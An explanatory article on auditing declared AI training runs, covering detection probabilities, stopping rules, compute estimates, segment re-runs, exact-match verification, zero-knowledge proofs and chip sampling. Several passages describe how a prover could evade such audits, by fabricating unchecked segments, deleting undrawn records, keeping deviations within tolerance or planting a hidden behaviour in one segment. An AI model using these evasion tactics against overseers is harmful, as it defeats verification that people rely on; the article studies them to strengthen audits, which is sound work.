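# When to stop auditing declared AI training runs

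## What an audit of a training run checks, and why each further check tells less

An audit of a declared AI training run is an outside check on what a developer, or the state that hosts it, has reported about how an AI model was made. Training sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers at its core. Computers pass batches of data through the model, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this over many steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Engineers count the work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimal fractions). They usually save copies of the weights during training, which an auditor can check afterwards.

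Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, companies and cloud providers would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they ran on them. The declaration would include the model's weights, the training data and code, intermediate results, and figures on how heavily the chips were used. Because most of this is a developer's most valuable secret information, the auditor would check it only through technology that reveals a verdict and little else. A developer might also declare what the finished model can do, or that certain safety tests took place. The party that makes the claims is called the prover, and the party that checks them, which can be a government body or a third party, is called the verifier.

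The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists three reasons to check: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let compliant parties demonstrate their compliance. Rival states need checks more because, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state may see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement, so its partners cannot rely on goodwill. Much of the attention goes to computing power, partly because the size of a training run sometimes serves as a proxy for the resulting model's risk, and partly because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify.

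Nearly all of this is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the prover had to declare. If a developer accurately reports three training runs but omits a fourth, an auditor could recompute every step of the three and find no error.

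Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into checking correctness and checking completeness. To establish correctness, the verifier has to confirm that the declared computation took place as described, and then that it complied with the rules, since a prover can honestly report something forbidden and hope nobody notices. For completeness, the verifier has to rule out both unreported work in known data centres and data centres that nobody reported. For the known ones, Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping in which the operator accounts for what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

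Random sampling helps an auditor check whether the listed items are correct, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) acknowledge this limit for their own protocol in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. They note that the same limit appears in auditing standards and that election auditors leave completeness to a separate compliance audit.

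The distinction matters for deciding when to stop because a prover who wants to hide something will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. The detection probability of the whole regime is then roughly that of its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues put it. If checks of declared records have a 99% chance of catching a violation and the search for hidden data centres has a 20% chance, the whole regime has about a 20% chance, and more work on the records will not raise it. This approximation does not cover a prover who spreads small violations over several parts.

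### Closing an audit, thinning audits out, ending the regime

"Ending the audits" can mean three different decisions. A verifier can close one audit by accepting the declaration and making no further checks on that run. It can audit less often, say once a year instead of four times. Or the parties can end the regime, so that nobody declares or checks anything.

Clean results on a run that finished in March are direct evidence about that run, but weaker evidence about a run that starts in September, perhaps on other chips and under more commercial pressure. A decision to audit less often depends on predicting what will happen in those later runs. Ending the regime requires the stronger assumption that the prover would comply without checks. The prover may have complied because it expected checks, so a clean record under inspection is not evidence of how it would behave without them. If a verifier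 closes one audit too early, the next audit may still uncover the violation, provided that the prover has to keep its records, but there is no next audit once the regime has ended. The calculations that follow are about closing a single audit and do not by themselves justify auditing less often or ending the regime.

### The detection formula

Suppose that a share *f* of the items in a declaration is false. An item can be a stretch of the training computation, a log entry or a chip. One random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one finding is

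1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 5%, the first 45 checks give a 90% probability of detection. The next 45 raise it by nine percentage points, to 99%, and another 45 raise it by less than one point, to 99.9%.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reach the same figures for a different purpose. They propose that auditors question staff at AI companies to find out whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce. If 5% of contributions would fail, 14 audits have a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, 45 have a 90% chance and 90 have a 99% chance. If 25% would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When failure rates are low, Bodkin and colleagues advise auditors to also use signs of risk to choose what to audit, because random selection alone needs too many audits to give early warning.

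The formula depends on conditions that an adversary will try to break. The prover must fix the list before anyone knows which items the verifier will draw, by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, called a commitment. The prover must also be unable to repeat the draw. Karamuk and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which the verifier inspects 100. They calculate that a prover escapes with probability 0.35 on a single attempt, but with probability 0.88 if it can secretly make five attempts and present the best one. Missing records must also count as failures, or the prover will discard the bad ones.

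The prover also chooses the share *f*. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides the fine-tuning of a model (further training on a narrower set of data) into blocks, which the customer can recompute individually. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a random sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. But an attacker who knows the system will tamper with as few blocks as possible, and if only one block is bad, the same sample has a 1% chance of including it. An auditor therefore has to start by working out the smallest number of items that the violation would have to affect. Sampling chips from a data centre raises the same problem, with much smaller shares.

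The case of a single false block is also an exception to the rule that each further check adds less. If exactly one block in 1,000 is false and the auditor never checks a block twice, every check adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of detection. An auditor who thinks the first check is worth doing therefore has no reason to stop before the last. Further checks add less when false blocks are common enough that earlier checks have probably found one.

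### Provers who fear exposure

The number of checks needed also depends on what sort of cheat the verifier expects. Cryptographers traditionally modeled two kinds of adversary: a semi-honest one, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious one, which may do anything. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* adds a third kind between these, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They consider this a fair description of many companies and governments.

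Their definition requires the honest parties to detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. A cheat who accepts that risk may still succeed. In their basic construction, one party sends two encrypted versions of a computation and the other opens one at random to check that it is sound, so ε = 1/2. If there are ten versions and nine are opened, ε rises to 9/10.

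*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the model to AI agreements between rival states. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the prover would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from the violation. A detection probability just above 25% is then enough, and with *f* = 5% six checks reach that, far fewer than the 45 needed to be fairly sure of finding the violation.

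The saving is real only if the penalty is real and the prover expects all six checks. A verifier who stops after two clean checks saves money on this audit, but provers learn to expect only two. Game theorists study this conflict in inspection games. In a single audit, the verifier should therefore treat the announced checks as a minimum and apply the reasoning about costs below only to further checks.

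### When the next check costs more than it is worth

The detection formula describes how good a test is. It does not give the probability that this particular prover has cheated, for which the verifier also needs a prior, an estimate made before the first check. Call it *p*. After *n* clean checks the probability of cheating has fallen to

*p*ₙ = *p*(1 − *f*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *f*)^*n* + 1 − *p*].

The next check will find something with probability *f* × *p*ₙ. If a detection is worth *V* and a check costs *c*, the verifier should stop once *f* × *p*ₙ × *V* falls below *c*, which is when 1/(*f* × *p*ₙ) rises above *V*/*c*. The verifier only needs to look one check ahead because every clean result lowers the chance of a finding, so a check that is not worth making now cannot lead to one that is.

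The figures in the table are constructed. They assume a prior of 10% and a violation that makes 5% of the items false.

| Clean checks so far | Detection probability | Probability of cheating | Chance that the next check finds something | Stop if a detection is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 200 checks |
| 45 | 90% | 1.1% | 0.05% | 1,800 checks |
| 90 | 99% | 0.11% | 0.005% | 18,000 checks |
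| 135 | 99.9% | 0.011% | 0.0005% | 180,000 checks |

So after 45 clean checks, stopping is right if a detection is worth less than about 1,800 times the cost of a check. The same rule gives the length of an audit from the value of a detection. A detection worth 1,000 checks justifies 34 of them, one worth 10,000 justifies 79, and one worth a million justifies 169. Each tenfold increase in value adds about 45 checks, so a verifier who is unsure by a factor of ten what a detection is worth can still plan an audit of roughly the right length.

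The prior is harder to agree on. A suspicious rival who starts with a 50% probability of cheating still puts it at 9% after 45 clean checks, and should continue unless a detection is worth less than about 220 checks. Two competent auditors can therefore see the same results and disagree about stopping without either being mistaken. Baker and colleagues remark that a verifier might accept 90% credence in compliance as sufficient, which is different from a 90% probability of detecting cheating. A verifier whose prior for cheating is 10% has that credence before any checks, whereas the suspicious rival needs more than forty clean ones to reach it. Auditors who cannot settle on a prior but want to stop when the evidence suffices can use e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the auditor stops.

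A check has value only if it can affect a decision, so *V* depends on what is being decided. If a government would license the model whatever the auditor found, even a certain detection would be worth very little to it. If a hidden run could upset a treaty, *V* may be so large that the auditor would exhaust any ordinary budget before reaching the stopping point.

The cost *c* includes both the auditor's time and the false alarms that some checks raise about honest provers. Recomputed results differ slightly from one machine to another, so the auditor has to allow a tolerance, and a wide tolerance makes cheating easier to hide. Cankaya observes that the auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether an evasion attempt, a random hardware fault or an error in the checking software caused it. Letting provers dismiss mismatches as malfunctions weakens deterrence, but if the verifier treats every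 mismatch as a violation, the agreement soon collapses.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows by the same formula as the chance of detection. Suppose, again as a constructed case, that 1% of checks on honest items raise an alarm. An honest prover then has a 36% chance of at least one alarm in 45 checks, and 60% in 90. Cheating is also less likely after a late alarm than after an early one. With the prior of 10%, an alarm on the first check puts the probability of cheating at about 40%, while the same alarm after 45 clean checks puts it at only about 6%. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to ambiguous signs in steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the cluster. The expected cost of these steps belongs in *c*. If following up an alarm costs as much as 100 checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% doubles the expected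 cost of each check.

### The blind-spot floor

So far every violation has been within reach of the checks. Suppose now that 30% of the violations the verifier worries about lie in a blind spot, where the method cannot see them however often the auditor repeats it. An unreported data centre is in the blind spot of any check on declared records. Clean results are no evidence against such a violation, since the results would be clean in any case. If *b* is the share in the blind spot, the probability of cheating can never fall below

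*pb* / (*pb* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10% and *b* = 30%, this floor is about 3.2%. The probability is 3.9% after 45 clean checks and 3.3% after 90, and further checks barely lower it. Without the blind spot, 90 clean checks would have lowered it to 0.11%. These numbers are also invented, and the 30% in particular is an assumption.

An auditor cannot tell from the results whether the checks have a blind spot. After 45 clean checks, the next one has a 0.05% chance of finding something if there is no blind spot and about a 0.04% chance if there is. Either chance is low enough to justify stopping checks of this kind. If there is no blind spot, the question is nearly settled and the verifier can close the audit, but if there is one, a good part of the original doubt remains and more checks of this kind would do little to reduce it.

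To tell the two apart, the verifier has to examine the method itself. It can list the ways of cheating that would leave the sampled items unchanged. Or it can hire a red team, people who attack a system on behalf of those who rely on it, and count the staged violations that the method misses. Baker and colleagues list red-teaming among the work that most proposed verification methods still need.

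If the blind spot is large, the money should go to a different kind of check. For the verifier with 45 clean results and a 30% blind spot, one inspection with an even chance of exposing a violation hidden there would find something with a probability of about 1.6%. That is about forty times the probability for one more ordinary check, so the inspection would be the better purchase at up to forty times the price.

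## Checking a declared run: compute totals and re-run samples

The total amount of compute is the easiest part of a declaration to check, because an auditor can estimate it in two ways from different figures. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call these the hardware-based and the parameter-based approach. The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

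compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the number of FLOP that a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The parameter-based estimate starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

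Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that it trains on. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

### When a better estimate would change nothing

In a hypothetical example, a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also declares 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and a utilisation of 40%. Those chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second, so the run should have taken 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. If the developer's records show 17 days of training, the compute estimated from the chips and training time agrees with the compute estimated from the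 parameters and tokens.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. For an auditor who only has to decide which side of this threshold the run falls on, the main uncertainty is utilisation, which is hard to observe from outside. At 35% utilisation, the same 17 days come to 5.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 50% to 7.5 × 10^24, both below the threshold. The chips would have had to average 67% for the run to cross it. Once the auditor has ruled that out and trusts the chip count and the dates, further work on the total will not change the decision.

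A run far above the threshold doesn't need a precise compute figure either. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The true figure could be a third of that and still exceed 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the developer in the example had declared 15 trillion tokens and 26 days. The parameter-based estimate is then 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the range for a utilisation of 35% to 50% is 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. The decision depends on whether the chips averaged more or less than 44%, so logs that could settle this are worth obtaining. The parameter-based estimate does not depend on utilisation, but it cannot settle the question either, because the run would have exceeded the threshold if the developer had left slightly more than a tenth of its tokens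 out of the declaration.

When a run is close to the threshold, the definition of training compute can matter as much as the measurement. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also note that developers now train on data generated by other models and update their models so often that it is hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one. If the developer with 9 × 10^24 FLOP had spent another 1.5 × 10^24 on generating training data, the case would depend on whether that amount counts, and measurement can't settle that. The auditor also has to count only the parameters used for each token, which in some models are a small part of the total. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active at a time, so using the full number would overstate its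 training compute about thirtyfold.

Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two estimates as one possible way to verify a declared total. Suppose a developer trained on 20 trillion tokens for 35 days but declares only 10 trillion. The hardware figures then imply a utilisation of 20%, which needs an explanation. But if the developer also declares half the actual number of days, the estimates agree again. Both estimates use the developer's own figures, so an auditor learns more from one outside figure, such as the hours a cloud provider billed, than from refining either calculation.

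Even an accurate total doesn't show what the chips computed. In the working draft on verification between rival states, Cankaya argues that totals are not enough for such an agreement, because they reveal little about whether a party is following rules on what kinds of models it may build or how it may use them. Chips that performed the declared number of operations may have trained a different model or used other data. To check, the auditor has to repeat some of the work.

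### Re-running a sample

People who hand computing work to strangers have long used spot checks to find out whether the strangers did it. Jia and colleagues brought the idea to the training of AI models in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. The trainer logs checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs part of the log and compares the results. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, adapt this to scientists who check each other's models. Their procedure has six steps:

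1. Before training, the developer posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, the design of the model and the training procedure.
2. During training, the developer divides the run into segments, each of 50 training steps in the experiments. For every segment it stores the weights at the start and at the end, the order of the data, and the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.
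3. After each full pass through the data, it combines the fingerprints of these records into one commitment and publishes it. From then on it cannot alter a record unnoticed.
4. The verifier draws segments at random, using a number that nobody could have known before the commitment.
5. The developer hands over the records of those segments. The verifier checks them against the commitment, loads the starting weights and repeats the training steps.
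6. The verifier measures how far its own end weights lie from the committed ones and divides this by the distance that the weights moved during the segment. If the resulting error exceeds a tolerance, the run fails.

The verifier re-runs short segments from stored starting points because an honestly reported segment gives the same result again, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the whole training from scratch would not show whether the declared run was honest, because two honest runs that begin with different random weights end with different, equally valid models.

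AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. It splits the work into blocks by both model layer and training step, so that each block is small enough to re-run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. The provider stores only the values at the edges of each block.

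In the earlier example of 100 altered blocks among 1,000, checking 29 blocks instead of ten would raise the chance of detection from 65% to 95%. Using smaller blocks also helps. If the blocks were half the size and the altered share stayed the same, checking 1% of them would mean 20 draws and an 88% chance of detection. The verifier would re-run the same amount of computation as with ten full-size blocks, but the provider would have more edges to record.

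### What ten segments caught

Nguyen and colleagues tested their framework on 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small model, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some runs were honest. In others, the trainer reversed part of the weight adjustments at every step, corrupted part of the data, or stopped early and invented the rest of the record. The verifier re-ran ten segments of each run and checked the statistics in the run's record.

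The framework rejected every run with reversed adjustments or corrupted data, since these left traces in every segment. Fabricated records were harder to catch. When the trainer had fabricated 10% of the run, between 31% and 47% of the fabricated runs passed both checks, depending on the kind of model. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did. For these three levels of fabrication, the detection formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% would pass the re-runs. In the worst group, 22 of 45 fabricated runs (49%) passed the re-run check on its own, and in 21 of these the ten segments drawn had missed the fabricated part. The framework rejected no honest runs of two of the models and 4.4% of the honest runs of the third, an image classifier.

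For the statistical check, the verifier trained its own model under the same blueprint and used it to judge whether the developer's record looked normal. This check could not recognise invented records, because the developer had copied their statistics from the genuine part of the run. A fabricated run looked more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Studying these statistics for longer would not have helped the verifier find the fabrication.

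The verifier in this experiment had no computational reason to stop at ten segments. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, but most of that was the verifier's own training run. Re-running the ten segments took at most 1.4 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that re-running 29 segments, enough to catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, would take one to four seconds.

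The balance would be different for a large model. If the 17-day run in the example above had 10,000 segments, each would last about 150 seconds, and re-running 29 of them would use about 0.3% of the original compute. A verifier might have enough compute for that, but not for a comparison run, which would take another 17 days on 10,000 chips. It would therefore have to find its tolerance in some other way.

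The experiment also shows a problem with fixing the number of checks in advance. To save storage, the developer learns after each pass through the data which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the others. If it knows that the verifier will draw ten, it can count them and fabricate the rest of the run after the tenth without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer can't predict later draws from earlier ones. The developer then never knows whether the last check is over, and the verifier can still plan the expected length of the audit.

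In these runs, a trainer who tampered with a single segment, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught. The framework also does not yet check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so a developer could present the records of one run and the model from another. To detect such a substitution, the verifier in *Training Witnesses* (2026) computes a short digest of the final weights and looks for it in the record of the run. Adversaries could forge some early proofs of training for less than the cost of honest training. Nguyen and colleagues did not test their framework against forged records designed to pass a re-run.

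### The floor under a noisy comparison

Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in different orders, so a re-run may not exactly match even an honest segment, and the comparison needs a tolerance.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifier finds when it re-runs honest segments of its own. For the image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment passes even if its recorded end point is off by 84% of the distance the weights moved.

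One cheat in the experiment benefited from this. The verifier drew the segment in which the trainer stopped working after 35 of the 50 steps. The error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed. A second re-run would have given much the same error.

The detection formula needs a correction for such cases. Let *q* be the probability that re-running a false segment exposes it. The chance of at least one finding in *n* checks is then

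1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*.

If 10% of the segments are false and *q* is one half, the verifier needs to re-run 59 segments for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 29 if every re-run were conclusive. If the prover keeps every deviation below the tolerance, *q* is zero and no number of re-runs will detect the violation. The verifier would need a tighter tolerance or a different method.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) deals with the same problem in multi-stage AI systems whose outputs vary much more. A single re-run can make an honest record look false or a false one look honest, so the verifier takes the median of several. More re-runs make the median steadier, but the threshold still determines how large a deviation must be to count.

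Some stages also depend on outside events, such as a reply from an online service. The prover records the reply, and the verifier feeds it back in during the re-run. The verifier can then confirm that the output fits the recorded reply, but not that the service sent it. Training runs in which a model uses live tools would have the same weakness.

### Matching to the last bit

If honest re-runs always gave the same numbers, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) examined how close current systems come to this for inference, the use of a finished model. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work among the chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Results also matched across different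 physical chips of the same type rented from two cloud companies.

The only random differences came from a few routines in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. All other differences came from conditions that the prover can record for the verifier. Most of these conditions stay fixed, so the prover only has to log one extra integer, the batch size, each time the model runs.

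The verifier does not need the prover's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, then tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. In the most complicated part of the model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those of the real chip.

Rounding errors can then serve as evidence. A major update to the software library changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so a prover who misreported its software version would fail the comparison. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require provers to use software whose rounding depends on the batch size, so that undeclared extra work in a batch would detectably change the rounding.

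With exact matching, the number of samples matters again. Cankaya calculates that if a prover misreports 0.1% of its records, re-running 3,200 sampled text sequences detects the misreporting with 96% probability. Re-running 32,000 sequences reduces the chance of missing it to about one in 10^14. Most of the additional 28,800 checks are wasted if the verifier is only concerned about violations of 0.1% or more, but they are useful if it also worries about violations of 0.01%, which the larger sample detects with 96% probability.

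The calculation treats the sequences as independent draws, but they come in 50 batches of 64. If a prover falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 draws and about a 5% chance of catching it. The verifier should therefore count the units that a cheat would falsify together.

So far the evidence for exact matching covers only inference. Training also includes the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and some common software for this step uses the routines with random order. Developers can replace them, but this slows training somewhat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact reproducibility slowed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. Large runs often split single layers across several chips, and in that case the existing reproducible settings cut the communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre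 and colleagues propose new software for such runs.

### Proofs instead of re-runs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince the verifier that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. The verifier would not have to repeat the computation, but producing the proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They add that slow proofs might be more acceptable for training than for inference, because developers train a model far less often than they use it. However, Baker and colleagues have estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times for training.

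| Method | Work checked | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | Ten segments of a run with up to 500,000 parameters | At most 1.4 seconds, after preparations (mainly a comparison run) that cost more than retraining | Measured |
| Imitating chips in software (Cankaya) | 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters | About 30 processors | Estimated |
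| Zero-knowledge proof of inference (Anchuri and colleagues) | One pass through a model with 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes | Measured in earlier work |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | One training step of a model with 13 billion parameters, of which only a small part changes | About 250 seconds | Measured in earlier work |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 2% to 10% of the training cost for the developer, plus the proofs | Estimated |

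Sampling makes even slow proofs practical. In the working draft, Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers users' requests. If the operator set aside 100 chips for proofs, it could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. A day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. With 1,000 chips, that limit would fall to 0.0028%. These numbers are also for inference, with a model of 13 billion parameters.

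Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend sampled proofs to training. The developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results throughout the run. The auditor would pick a step, and the developer would repeat it on its own chips and prove that randomly chosen values from it fit the fingerprints. The researchers expect this proof to take far less computation than earlier methods because it would cover only those values and use the chips' actual rounding. They estimate that a first usable version would take about 36 months. They list thirteen open problems, including a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which nobody has yet demonstrated. They concede that failure on this problem could force a redesign.

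They propose sampling 4,605 values per check, which is more than a decision could need. If 1% of the values were wrong, a sample of that size would miss the error with a probability of 10^−20, and 459 values would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting it. Long before the chance of a miss falls to 10^−20, the auditor has more reason to worry about a bug in the proof software or a tampered network sensor.

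The location of samples can matter more than their number. Anchuri and colleagues developed a fast test of whether a provider used the promised model. They first considered checking individual values at random places inside the model. But when a provider had used a different model, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer often passed. They now follow a random path from the output back to the input and check the calculation at every layer. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof, but it reveals some of the model's internal values and gives a weaker guarantee.

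### When the results do not match

The architecture in Cankaya's working draft separates collecting evidence from evaluating it. Network taps on the data centre's cables copy the traffic and send the verifier only fingerprints of it, while the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the prover must enter the matching data into an isolated group of computers in the prover's building. There, machines that each side trusts re-run the computation separately and release a result only if they agree.

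The taps close a gap in ordinary re-execution, where all the records come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that without an independent witness, a developer could commit to a consistent record of a computation that its cluster never performed. The stored fingerprints also make it less risky to close an audit, because the verifier can recheck an old run with better software if the developer is required to keep the data. Cankaya expects training to be harder to monitor than inference, because the taps would have to surround a whole training cluster or handle the heavy traffic inside it.

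A check in this system can fail in three ways. If the prover cannot produce data that match a fingerprint, the prover has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the prover may have described the computation falsely or run something else, or there may have been a technical fault. If the results from the two sides' machines don't match, the machines release nothing. Cankaya wants the second and third cases investigated.

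Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before using it, so that they learn which false alarms are typical. They should also agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, with increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, that reliably determines whether each one came from technical error or malice. The working draft does not design this procedure, but it asks readers what the inspection of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could contribute.

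The verifier could first repeat the re-run on other machines. If the mismatch disappears, the verifier's equipment was probably at fault. If it persists, the prover's record is wrong, but a defective chip may have caused the error during the original run. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing it from deliberate deviation as an open problem. Exact matching makes this problem more urgent because it flags even a single wrong bit, which a tolerance would have allowed.

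The parties will probably have to excuse some mismatches as hardware faults. If they excuse one mismatch per 1,000 re-run segments, a prover with reliable chips could falsify about one segment in 1,000 and blame the hardware. A larger sample would only confirm that the mismatch rate was within the limit. The parties should therefore set the limit no higher than the fault rate they measured on honest runs. Investigators should also check where the mismatches occur, since hardware faults are unlikely to cluster in the segments where a false record would help the prover most.

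## Sampling chips to find runs that were not declared

Re-running declared work cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. To find one, an inspector has to examine the chips, which did the work whether or not anyone reported it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, gave the first detailed answer to how many chips the inspector would have to examine. Its inspection scheme is a high-level design with several unsolved parts, and its numbers come from calculation.

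The chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The prover stores this snapshot, and the chip keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of it in storage that only the firmware can write to. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew them could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. For every training run, the prover also keeps a transcript of the data, settings and intermediate weights, and reports fingerprints of it.

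The verifier draws chips at random from a register of every chip the prover owns. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the weight fingerprints stored on it and looks for signs of tampering. For each fingerprint, the prover has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from. The verifier checks the transcript by re-running segments of the run. A chip usually holds only a fragment of a large model, but the fragment contains millions or billions of values, and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The prover needs transcripts even for small runs, because without one the verifier cannot tell whether a fragment belongs to a small model or a large one.

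Chips could report their logs remotely, but someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Shavit relies on inspectors because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide.

### Sixty-two chips a month

The number of chips to inspect is

*s* = [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*.

Two letters have a different meaning here from the one they had in the detection formula and the table of priors:

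- *s* is the number of chips the verifier inspects in each monitoring period.
- *p* is the probability of catching the run that the verifier wants to reach.
- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP.
- *a* is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the prover owns.
- *T*ₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the longest the verifier is willing to wait after the run has ended.
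- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip saves each day.

The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so *H*/(*aTC*) is the share of the prover's chips that took part. The term 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ) is the probability that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. Their product is the probability that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run. The rest of the expression comes from solving the detection formula for the number of checks and spreading a long run's checks over several periods.

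One row of Shavit's table covers a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by a prover with 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, a common data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. The run would occupy about 3,820 of these chips, or 3.8%, for 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used in the run would hold a trace of it. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and inspecting 62 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching it. Inspecting another 62 raises that chance only to 99%. Over a year, the formula gives about 760 inspections. Shavit's table lists 771, which matches a slightly simplified version of the formula.

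The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the prover's chips run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 9,500 chips, and 25 inspections a month would be enough.

The 90% chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped before reaching the limit, so only snapshots from later in the run are incriminating. To have the same chance of detecting a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier has to halve *H* in the formula, which increases the sample to about 126 chips a month.

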